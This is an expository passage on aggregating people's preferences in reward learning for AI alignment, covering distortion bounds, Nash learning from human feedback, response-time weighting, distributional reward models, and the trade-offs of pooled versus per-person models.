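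Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large the loss can be. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone answers according to Bradley-Terry with the same multiplier, β. At β = 4.6, a person who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

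Some distortion is unavoidable because a person's answers change less than proportionally as their preference gets stronger. Suppose 19% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 81% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The first group chooses A 99% of the time, and the second chooses B 61% of the time. Overall, people choose A about half the time, so their answers show no preference for A even though its average utility is about 2.3 times B's.

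If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 43% of the highest average utility at β = 4.6 (a distortion of about 2.34), even with unlimited people. For a pooled fit, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most about 5.5, which guarantees only 18%. That limit applies when the system can choose any option. If it has to stay close to an original language model, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two options in a pair aren't drawn independently, distortion has no upper limit.

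These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller. The ratios also depend on putting everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1, which is again a judgment about how to compare people.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee of 2.34 in all these settings. It looks for a mix of options that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the five-person example, it chooses A with or without C. However, it produces a policy for one set of options, not a score for each option. To use the method on new options, a designer would need a model that predicts what share of people prefer one new option to another, and would have to search for the best mix again each time the options change.

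### Response times and several functions

Response times can provide some of the information missing from anonymous choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows how to estimate average utility even if each person answers only one question. The method gives quick answers more weight, with the weights set so that each weighted answer equals, on average, that person's difference in utility between the two options. Averaging the weighted answers then estimates the average difference. In tests, the error of a method that used only choices stopped shrinking with more data. The new method matched one that was given people's decision threshold in advance.

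This threshold is how much evidence a person needs before deciding, and the method assumes it is the same for everyone. If it isn't, a cautious person may take longer over a choice they care a lot about, and the method may treat their preference as weak. The assumption is therefore another rule for comparing people. Developers would also have to record response times, which standard datasets for language models don't include.

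Siththaranjan and colleagues instead learn a range of possible utilities for each option. They tested this on a dataset where half the comparisons asked which reply was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful, without recording which question each labeller had answered. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. Scoring replies by the low end of their range reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The same version preferred the harmful reply 32% of the time when it scored replies by their average, so the improvement came from being cautious about replies that divided the labellers.

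Keeping several complete value functions shows whether the people who like A also like B, while a range for each option shows only that people disagree about that option. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that group people with similar preferences, learn a reward model for each group, and then choose, for example, the policy that is best for the worst-off group. Grouping people requires several answers from each person, so one anonymous answer each isn't enough.

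### The practical case for pooling

The main advantage of pooling is that it needs few answers from each person. The heart study's 26 participants gave about 1,000 answers in total, excluding the test questions. A pooled fit could instead use one answer from each of 1,000 people, who could be much more representative of the public and would be less likely to give up halfway. Individual models need far more answers from each person. In simulations by Noothigattu and colleagues with ten features and five options, a vote among models learned from 30 answers per person picked the same winner as a vote based on true preferences 84% of the time, rising to 92% with 100 answers per person.

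A pooled fit is also fairly safe when people mostly agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average have the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. The condition fails when people disagree much more about some options than about others, as they do about the Pell Grant information.

Partial pooling is a compromise. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that 13 answers per person are too few for accurate models of individual Moral Machine users, so it lets models of whole countries vote instead. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) does the same with 137 countries. This preserves differences between countries but hides differences within them, and gives a small country the same vote as a large one. Noothigattu and colleagues mention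 later work that keeps a model for each person but assumes that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. This uses other people's answers to supplement each person's own, and it predicted Moral Machine choices more accurately.

Designers can put off choosing between these methods by storing each person's answers under a random number instead of a name. They can then start with a pooled fit and switch to individual or group models as people answer more questions.
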